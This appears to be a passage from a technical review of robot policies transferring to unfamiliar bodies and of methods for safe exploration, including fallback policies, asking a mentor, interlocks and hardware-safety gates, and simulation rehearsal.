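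Ai and colleagues also tested tasks for which they had not deliberately collected robot data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They write that asking only for the result would not have worked, so a person gave π0.7 step-by-step spoken instructions. However, similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other groups.

Ai and colleagues question how new such tasks really are, because their dataset is so large that it may contain a related skill under another label or as part of another task. In one experiment, removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This suggests that π0.7 builds new behaviour from a wide range of recorded skills, but it doesn't show which recordings matter for which task.

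Ai and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference, because a model that recombines old skills can still save its users from collecting new data. But it does matter for safety. They report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks and pairings, and often above 90% for familiar ones. If even the developers can't tell which tasks are familiar, a user can't easily tell when the robot needs closer supervision.

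### A million simulated bodies

Researchers can film more kitchens and towels fairly cheaply, but every new kind of robot costs money to buy and operate. Zha and colleagues note that Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings, covers only a few dozen types of robot. Fan and colleagues instead generated a million robot arms in simulation, varying their joints, lengths, masses and grippers. Their software rejected 84.4% of the designs because parts of the arm collided with each other, and 97.5% of the rest because they couldn't reach typical grasping positions, which left about four designs in a thousand.

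A planning program then moved these arms through simulated tasks, and Fan and colleagues kept the successful attempts. This gave them about 1.03 million recordings from roughly 800,000 bodies. No human demonstrated the movements, and human data entered mainly through the pretrained components that process images and language.

The OmniAct policy also receives a description of the robot it controls, which gives each joint's position and direction of motion as seen from each camera. OmniAct completed 63.0% of 2,000 simulated trials in which both the robot and the scene were new. A policy trained on the same recordings without this description completed 57.9%, and π0.5 completed 17.8%, so most of OmniAct's advantage over π0.5 can't come from the description.

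The success rate fell to 56.5% with half the training bodies and to 36.2% with one eighth. However, each body had on average only slightly more than one recording, so fewer bodies also meant fewer recordings. The experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra control some of the simulated arms. Astra had completed 9.6% of its trials after 200 steps, 41.1% after 500 and 54.8% after 1,000. On the same kinds of task, OmniAct had completed 43.9% after 200 steps and 64.7% after 500. Astra's sample was much smaller, with a standard error of almost six points at the longer limits, but it clearly needed more steps than OmniAct. Fan and colleagues observed that Astra kept trying different solutions. This is a useful way to explore an unfamiliar body and far better than moving at random, but on a real arm, each extra attempt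 could knock something over.

They then tested OmniAct and other policies on two real arms, with 20 pick-and-place trials on each. OmniAct had trained on neither.

| Policy | Franka successes | OpenYAM successes |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 | 13 |
| OmniAct's training data, no joint description | 11 | 0 |
| MolmoAct2, separate version for each arm | 14 | 7 |
| LAP | 8 | 0 |

The OpenYAM has a shorter reach than about 99% of the generated arms in the simulated collection, which makes it an unusual body. The joint description seems to have mattered far more on this arm than in simulation. This may be because a policy can manage without the description when a new arm resembles enough of the training bodies, as a typical one may. However, this is an inference from a single arm, and the difference between 13 and 7 successes could be due to chance.

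OmniAct is the strongest evidence here that developers can do without human demonstrations on a new robot body. It used examples from a simulator and a planner instead. But the real-world comparison covered only picking up objects and putting them down, and its training did not include two-armed robots or humanoids.

### The gripper in the camera image

Many robots have a camera on the wrist, so the gripper takes up a large part of every image. A model trained on images of only one gripper can come to depend on that gripper's appearance. Piseno and colleagues tested whether hiding the gripper would help a model work with a different one.

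Their method, Cloak, calculates which parts of the image the gripper covers from its known shape and the positions of its joints. The vision encoder divides the image into 256 patches and combines information from them using the weights

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+A\right).$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each patch is to every other patch, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The entries of $A$ are 0 for visible patches and $-\infty$ for hidden ones. Softmax takes the exponential of each number, and $e^{-\infty}=0$, so the hidden patches have no influence on the others. During training, Piseno and colleagues randomly change the outline of the hidden area so that the model doesn't learn to depend on the shape of one gripper.

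Separate software adapts the model's commands to the new body. It works out where the tips of the original gripper would have gone and moves two tips of the new gripper to the same positions. On a five-fingered hand, it uses the thumb and middle finger.

Piseno and colleagues started from π0.5, a model already trained on data from other robots, and trained it further on recordings of a Franka arm with one type of gripper. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 48 trials that succeeded. The version of π0.5 without the mask used the same conversion software on the new bodies.

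| Body | π0.5, no mask | LAP | Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arm and gripper | 77.1 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Same arm, different gripper | 37.5 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| Same arm, five-fingered hand | 16.7 | 31.2 | 62.5 |
| YAM arm and gripper | 43.8 | 29.2 | 70.8 |

Hiding the gripper made little difference on the original robot but a large difference on the others. So for these tasks, the model mostly had the skill it needed, but the gripper's unfamiliar appearance hurt its performance. The model still needed the wrist camera, since average progress on the original gripper fell from 89.3% to 36.5% without it.

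π0.5 failed completely in Zha and colleagues' tests, but some of that failure may have come from incompatible commands that an engineer could translate. The middle rows show that a similar version of the model succeeded in some trials on every new body once software converted its commands. The two sets of tests used different robots and tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Piseno and colleagues consider the gripper's appearance the main obstacle to transfer, whereas Zha and colleagues emphasise how the model represents actions, and both could be right. According to Piseno and colleagues, the grippers in the LAP experiments all had two parallel jaws of the same colour, so those experiments would not have revealed much of the visual problem. Cloak's tests avoided most of the difficulties of contact because every task needed only two fingertips, and the five-fingered hand worked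 as a simple gripper.

For zero-shot transfer, the team also needed an accurate model of each new body and built a camera mount that put the hand's fingers in roughly the same part of the image as the original gripper. The mask can hide part of an object close to the gripper, and presumably also a cable or a person's finger.

### Collisions, excessive force and falls

The success and progress rates above don't measure how often accidents happen, and published counts of collisions, excessive force or falls on new robot bodies are hard to find. A robot fails a trial whether it misses a cup or smashes it, and it can succeed even after hitting something on the way. Ai and colleagues score one task, driving through a door, out of three points, with one point for not bumping into the doorway, so a robot that hits the frame can still get two.

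Models that score zero can behave very differently. In Zha and colleagues' tests, the model that represented movements as digits learned to predict almost no movement, so the robot would barely have moved. Fan and colleagues mark three models, including π0.5, as "N/S" on the OpenYAM arm, which means that the model fails or behaves completely unsafely on every attempt because it doesn't support that arm. The same mark could therefore cover both an arm that stands still and one that swings wildly and is likely to hurt someone.

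Piseno and colleagues stopped trials early if the robot risked damaging its gripper or hand. The number of these stops would be a useful rough measure of danger on each body, but the success rates don't separate them from trials in which the robot ran out of time. Lin and colleagues' progress score for the humanoid likewise doesn't show whether the robot ever lost its balance.

The failures that Piseno and colleagues describe look more like confident mistakes than random exploration. The version of π0.5 without the mask grasped a marker and the bowl around it together. In another trial, LAP failed to pick up a block and went on to the bowl with an empty gripper. A person using an unfamiliar digger would probably move each lever a little to see what happens. Training a robot policy on recordings of experts doing a task does little to produce this kind of testing.

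The same mistake can also be more dangerous on another body. Fan and colleagues list the Franka arm's mass as 18.3 kilograms and the OpenYAM's as 3.6, so at the same speed the Franka has about five times as much energy in a collision. A joint controller that acts like a spring applies a torque of

$$\tau=k\,(q_{\text{target}}-q),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness, $q_{\text{target}}$ the commanded joint angle and $q$ the actual one. If a table stops the arm one degree short of its target, the torque depends on $k$. Fan and colleagues' figures for stiffness are 3,500 for the Franka and 30 for the OpenYAM, so the Franka's joint would push more than 100 times as hard, unless a force limit or a separate safety layer intervened. Ai and colleagues hope to transfer skills from light, cheap robots to powerful industrial arms, where demonstrations are expensive. In that case, mistakes that did no harm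 on the light robot could become accidents on the heavy one.

Researchers would need many more trials to show that a robot is safe than to show that it can do a task. If a robot has no accidents in $n$ independent trials, the highest accident rate $h$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-h)^n=0.05.$$

For 20 trials, $h$ is about 14%. For LAP's 120 trials on new set-ups, it would be about 2.5%, even if all of them had been accident-free. Showing that the accident rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without an accident, more than twice as many as Zha and colleagues ran across all their models and robots.

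## Exploring safely without demonstrations

Thousands of trials can show that a robot rarely has accidents, but only if the robot and its surroundings survive the accidents it does have. If one wrong action would destroy either of them, the robot can't learn from its own experience which action that is. It needs another source of knowledge, such as demonstrations or one of the several substitutes researchers have tried.

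### Two unmarked doors

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a workshop, where it would receive a reward of 1 per minute from then on. The other opens onto an empty lift shaft, where it would never receive any reward again. If it stays in the corridor and sweeps the floor, it gets 0.6 per minute.

A door chosen at random is worth 0.5 per minute on average, so the robot does better to keep sweeping, but it gets 0.4 per minute less than a robot that knows the building. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help. In a second building with the doors swapped, the robot would see exactly the same things until it went through a door. So if it enters one with probability $q$, its chance of falling is at least $q/2$ in one of the two buildings. A sign on the door, a line in the documentation or one recording of a person walking into the workshop would solve the problem.

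*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a similar example, called "Heaven or Hell", to show that no algorithm can guarantee high reward without further assumptions. Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone resets it after each attempt. Without that assumption, the agent needs prior knowledge or outside help.

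Real equipment rarely gives so few clues. A lift shaft has a draught and usually a warning sign, and a pretrained model can interpret both. The example applies to the remaining cases, where neither the agent's prior knowledge nor safe observation can distinguish the good action from the fatal one.

### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that never rule anything out. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if

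$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr)=0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment $\nu$ whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the future reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. This is a weak requirement. Even a robot at the bottom of the lift shaft meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

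The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, any event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually unable to reach any situation where it could be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer come to harm.

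The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose the agent has pressed a button nine times and then stops. In one possible world consistent with everything it has seen, the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world can't ignore this one, so it presses again. The same argument applies to the eleventh press, and to every other behaviour the agent keeps getting the chance to try. If a behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $k$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about 37% after 100 tries and one in 23,000 after 1,000.

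An agent with expectations about which worlds are likely can avoid this fate by eventually giving up on exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes. If each reward is worth 10% less for every step of delay, one early try of the second action is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward. Another try is now worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and accepts a small chance of missing the better reward forever. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question he never settled because he never tested it.

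A pretrained agent also has expectations about which worlds are likely, and nobody designs one to succeed in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that such agents will destroy themselves. But it does rule out the hope that enough exploration will eventually make an agent both fully informed and safe.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

An agent may know one safe way to behave even if it doesn't know the best one. Wendl and colleagues, whose definition of safe exploration limits the expected cost of every episode to a budget $d$, propose a method called SOOPER that starts from such a policy. The cautious policy $\hat\pi$ can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

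$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term is the cost so far in this episode. $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then letting the cautious policy take over. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. The agent may take the action if $\Phi_t$ is below $d$; otherwise, the cautious policy acts.

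To make $Q_c$ pessimistic, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what the system will do and adds a penalty where they disagree. Suppose the budget is 10 and a racing car has already used 4. The networks predict that a fast turn will use 3 more, and their disagreement adds a penalty of 5. The total of 12 is over budget, so the cautious policy drives the corner instead. If later driving on similar corners reduces the penalty to 2, the total falls to 9 and the car may try the fast turn.

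The agent develops new behaviour inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage. An imagined run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. It therefore benefits from routes that earn more without using up the budget. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. On their project page, Wendl and colleagues explain that the best policy may not be among those the agent can currently show to be safe. The agent has to collect data that let it show more policies to be safe, even where it expects little reward.

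Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps to the budget. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The proofs assume that the system responds smoothly to small changes, that the uncertainty estimates are reliable, that someone resets the system after each episode, and that the cautious policy is safe. The budget limits only the average cost, so an unlucky episode can exceed it. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular dangerous states, and learning without resets, to future work.

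A test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car took 60 commands a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. In all five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning, and it eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, although the test covered only one task, on a small car that people could put back at the start.

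For an unfamiliar instrument, the hardest requirement to meet is the cautious policy. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained it on two million recorded steps, far more than anyone would have for a new machine. However, the recordings only need to contain enough to learn a safe way of operating, so they are easier to supply than demonstrations of doing the job well. In the corridor, sweeping is a safe policy, but SOOPER would probably keep sweeping forever, because nothing the robot can learn there reduces its uncertainty about the doors.

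### Asking a mentor

The robot could also ask someone who knows the building. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They score the agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Ordinary learning methods aim for a good average, which isn't enough here because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps.

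Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks can shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

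This also requires what they call local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. The assumption is that

$$\bigl|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\|s-s'\|,$$

where $\|s-s'\|$ is the distance between two situations and $L$ is a constant. In other words, advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. The agent first works out what it would do by itself. If it has received the same advice in a sufficiently similar situation, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks and copies the mentor's action. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions of what the mentor would do.

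In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues give bounds for $T$ steps when $n$ numbers describe each situation:

$$\text{extra risk}=O\!\left(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(v\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

$$\text{requests}=O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(v+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right).$$

Extra risk is the sum, over all steps, of how far the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's. The $O$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The number $v$ measures how complex the mentor's possible policies are, $\sigma$ is larger when situations are more evenly spread, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent encounters.

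Counting only the powers of $T$ in the bounds, an agent that works for a million steps asks for help about 32,000 times if one number describes its situation. With ten numbers, it asks about 534,000 times, on more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely useful when $n$ is large, and suggest that initial recorded data could greatly reduce the number of requests.

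The result also extends to ordinary rewards in environments with traps and no resets. The agent's average reward per step approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This standard is stricter than asymptotic optimality, because it compares a robot at the bottom of the lift shaft with a mentor still in the workshop. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, however, since the robot would follow a mentor who confidently walked into the shaft.

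A bigger practical problem is recognising unfamiliar situations. The proofs assume that the agent observes its full situation and measures similarity perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. A live database volume and a test volume may differ only in their identifiers, and an agent that considers them similar will delete the live one without asking. Plaut and colleagues answer such examples by saying that a good description of the situation would place the two far apart, but somebody has to know that the difference matters before they can include it.

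An agent could instead ask for help when it expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor more often the more information it expects to gain. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. However, it must start with a list of possible worlds that includes the real one, and computing its beliefs exactly is impractical.

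*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as an object having fallen off the table, and to call for help if they enter one anyway. This can save people from watching the robot constantly, but help that comes afterwards is useful only if a person can repair the situation, which is possible with a fallen block but not with a broken glass.

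### Interlocks

A microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door. This is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents a machine from operating in a dangerous condition. Engineers can fit similar limits between an agent and its equipment, which work even if the agent doesn't understand the danger.

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, use a safety layer called ATACOM, which changes a robot model's commands before they reach the motors:

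$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_{\text{drift}}(s)+a_{\text{err}}(s)+B(s)\,a_{\text{model}}.$$

The matrix $B(s)$ adjusts the model's command $a_{\text{model}}$ so that the robot moves along the boundary of the permitted region without crossing it. If the model commands a gripper already at its lowest permitted height to move sideways and down, the layer keeps the sideways movement and removes the downward one. The other terms compensate for the system's own motion and bring the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over the boundary. The layer can update 60 times a second, while the model produces commands 15 times a second.

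ATACOM requires a mathematical model of how the robot moves and an explicit formula for each limit. Tölle and colleagues covered important parts of the arm with imaginary spheres and put boxes around obstacles, and the software kept the spheres out of the boxes. For the tests, people drew the boxes.

Without the layer, a fine-tuned version of the robot model π0 often hit the table or knocked over obstacles while picking up objects. With the layer, all its movements stayed within the limits. Successful attempts took 25 seconds on average instead of 23. The success rate fell on the most crowded task but rose on the easiest, because the gripper no longer got knocked out of alignment by hitting the table.

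The layer also prevented violations in the air hockey experiment, where the model Octo had exceeded the limits even though its demonstrations were safe. It is less clear whether this test ran on hardware, because the shorter paper by Tölle and colleagues says it used the physical system, while their longer one reports 500 simulated episodes. In either case, the test shows that a few formulas can provide protection that the demonstrations did not.

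Laboratories can limit instrument settings in a simpler way. In *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*, Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected agents to a microscope that images magnetism with polarised light. Their system, AgentKerr, has a fixed configuration that limits values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths. Software checks every action against these limits, independently of the agent.

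In one run, an agent had to turn magnetic stripes into skyrmions, tiny whirls of magnetisation, without being given a procedure. It chose the length of each magnetic pulse within the limits. The seventh step wiped out all the skyrmions, and the agent then created new ones. The limits didn't need to prevent this mistake because the agent could undo it. They ruled out settings that the researchers considered unsafe for the hardware and left the agent free to learn by trial and error. Leutner and colleagues don't report how often the software blocked an action, so we can't tell from this run how much damage the limits prevented.

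Individual settings are harder to check when the agent writes whole programs. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for experiments that hold charged atoms in place with electric fields. The gate first runs the agent's program in a simulator, which lists every operation the program would send to the hardware. It then checks frequencies, amplitudes, voltages and pulses against limits for each device. If all values are within bounds, the gate issues a single-use permit for that exact program.

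If the program uses a device that isn't in the configuration, the gate blocks it and refers it to a person. The agent can't use the valve that admits oxygen at all. It also has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms, because a separate power supply controls the oven and the simulator can't check it.

The gate passed all 631 legitimate calibration programs in one test, so these protections needn't interfere with routine work. They do exclude some useful programs, because the simulator always assumes that a light detector counts zero photons and so follows only one path through a program that reacts to measurements. The gate rejects such programs when it identifies them, so it is unsuitable for experiments that must respond within nanoseconds. It also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense, and Wang and colleagues note that the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the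 devices.

The operator also has to choose the right limits. Several channels may each stay within their own limits but together send too much power into one laser beam, and the gate can enforce a limit on the total only if the operator has written one. Limits can also block useful actions. When the tunnelling microscope's motor jammed, the agent couldn't raise the drive voltage because it was locked.

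### Rehearsing in simulation

A robot can make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator first. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a mobile robot that learns a household task from one video of a person. The video shows what to do, but the robot has a different body, so it has to find its own movements.

Bahety and colleagues train a set of safety functions in simulation, each for one type of failure, such as hitting something, using too much force or losing grip. The simulated robot tries random and slightly altered movements, and each function learns to predict whether an action will cause its type of failure. On the real robot, SafeMimic proposes several movements close to the person's and rates each one by

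$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\max_i Q_{\text{safe},i}(s,a).$$

If a movement has a predicted 2% risk of collision, 30% risk of excessive force and 5% risk of losing grip, its rating is 30%, the highest of the three. The robot carries out a movement with a low rating. If it finds none safe enough, it backtracks and tries another way, with a different grip if necessary. Once it succeeds, it stores the solution so it needs less exploration next time.

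The safety functions receive the shapes of nearby surfaces as sets of points in space, because these differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Bahety and colleagues tested the robot on seven tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and loading an oven, and report that it learned more safely and efficiently than with other methods. They argue that learning to predict common dangers requires a less exact simulator than learning the whole task. This seems plausible, since walls are much the same in any kitchen, whereas wiping a board depends on details such as how hard to press.

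A simulator's errors can still carry over to the functions trained in it. If simulated drawers slide too easily, the force function will underestimate the risk with a real drawer that sticks. Leaving out a type of failure is worse, because no amount of rehearsal will make up for it. If simulated water does no damage, none of the functions will predict harm from spilling water on a laptop. Models trained in the same simulator can share this mistake, so disagreement between them may not reveal it.

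### Comparing the remedies on a vacuum chamber

Suppose a laboratory has built its own vacuum chamber, which no public text describes. The chamber has a heated filament and a valve that lets in air, and an agent has to open the valve to change a sample. Heating the filament and opening the valve are each safe separately, but if the agent opens the valve while the filament is still hot, the air burns the filament out, and a new one takes weeks to arrive.

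The agent could start with a cautious fallback, the laboratory's routine of switching the filament off and waiting an hour. SOOPER could then try shorter waits if a sensor can detect slight damage before the filament fails. If the filament shows no early damage, every shorter wait will seem safe until one destroys it.

An agent that asks for help would ask before opening the valve for the first time. It would need to ask again when the filament was hotter than before. But if the chamber has no temperature display, the hotter filament looks the same to the agent, which may not realise that it should ask.

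Separate limits on filament power and valve opening would not prevent the accident, but an interlock that keeps the valve shut for an hour after the filament switches off would. If 20 minutes is enough, this rule wastes 40 minutes on every sample.

Rehearsal helps only if the simulator includes the chemical reaction between hot metal and air. A simulator with only heat and gas flow might show that incoming air cools the filament faster. An agent that practised there could wrongly learn to save time by opening the valve early, while the real filament is still hot enough to react with the air.

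| Remedy | What someone must already know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious fallback | A safe routine and a way to measure harm | Lost output while the agent stays cautious |
| Asking for help | Safe actions in unfamiliar situations | The mentor's time |
| Interlocks | Which settings are dangerous, or which are safe | Useful actions that the limits also block |
| Rehearsal | How the equipment fails | Building and checking the simulator |

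The laboratory could use both an interlock and a mentor. An interlock on the valve costs little to build and protects the filament even when the agent misjudges, while a mentor can help with problems that nobody wrote a rule for. The gate for trapped-ion experiments already combines the two approaches by referring unlisted devices to a person. Human help in those experiments was useful for more than safety. The agent needed repeated advice from the operator to cancel magnetic noise from the power line, mostly because it kept improving an approach that had reached its limit.

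### When nobody knows which action is dangerous

Now suppose nobody in the laboratory knows that air destroys a hot filament. The engineers have no reason to lock the valve, and the simulator's builders have no reason to include the reaction. Rehearsal in simulation and interlocks against specific dangers then both fail, because both depend on knowing that fact.

A cautious fallback can still work when nobody knows about the hazard. The technicians may wait an hour for some other reason, such as to avoid burning their fingers, and the wait also protects the filament. An agent that keeps to this routine is safe, but the filament is at risk again when the agent starts to shorten the wait. Similarly, an interlock that permits only what people have done before can protect against unknown hazards, but not once it is relaxed to let the agent try something new.

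A mentor can also help without knowing about the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if people couldn't recognise the danger. The agent should therefore ask the mentor to do the task, not just to approve a plan. A technician who changes the sample herself will wait out of habit before opening the valve, but she may see no reason to refuse if the agent asks whether it may open the valve now.

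These remedies rely on knowing something safe to do, which is often easier than knowing everything that is dangerous. But they can greatly limit learning. If the racing car had kept its cautious policy forever, it would have earned only about half as much as it did after learning. A mentor can reduce that loss, but the bounds of Plaut and colleagues suggest that the mentor may have to answer questions for a long time.

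Without a safe routine or a knowledgeable mentor, the agent faces the same problem as in the corridor with two doors. The laboratory can still give it something expendable to practise on, such as a cheap spare filament. Exploring before doing the real job, as in explore-then-act, makes sense there because the worst result is a known and acceptable loss. If the chamber has only one filament and no one can replace it, the remaining safe choice is to leave the valve shut and do without the new sample.
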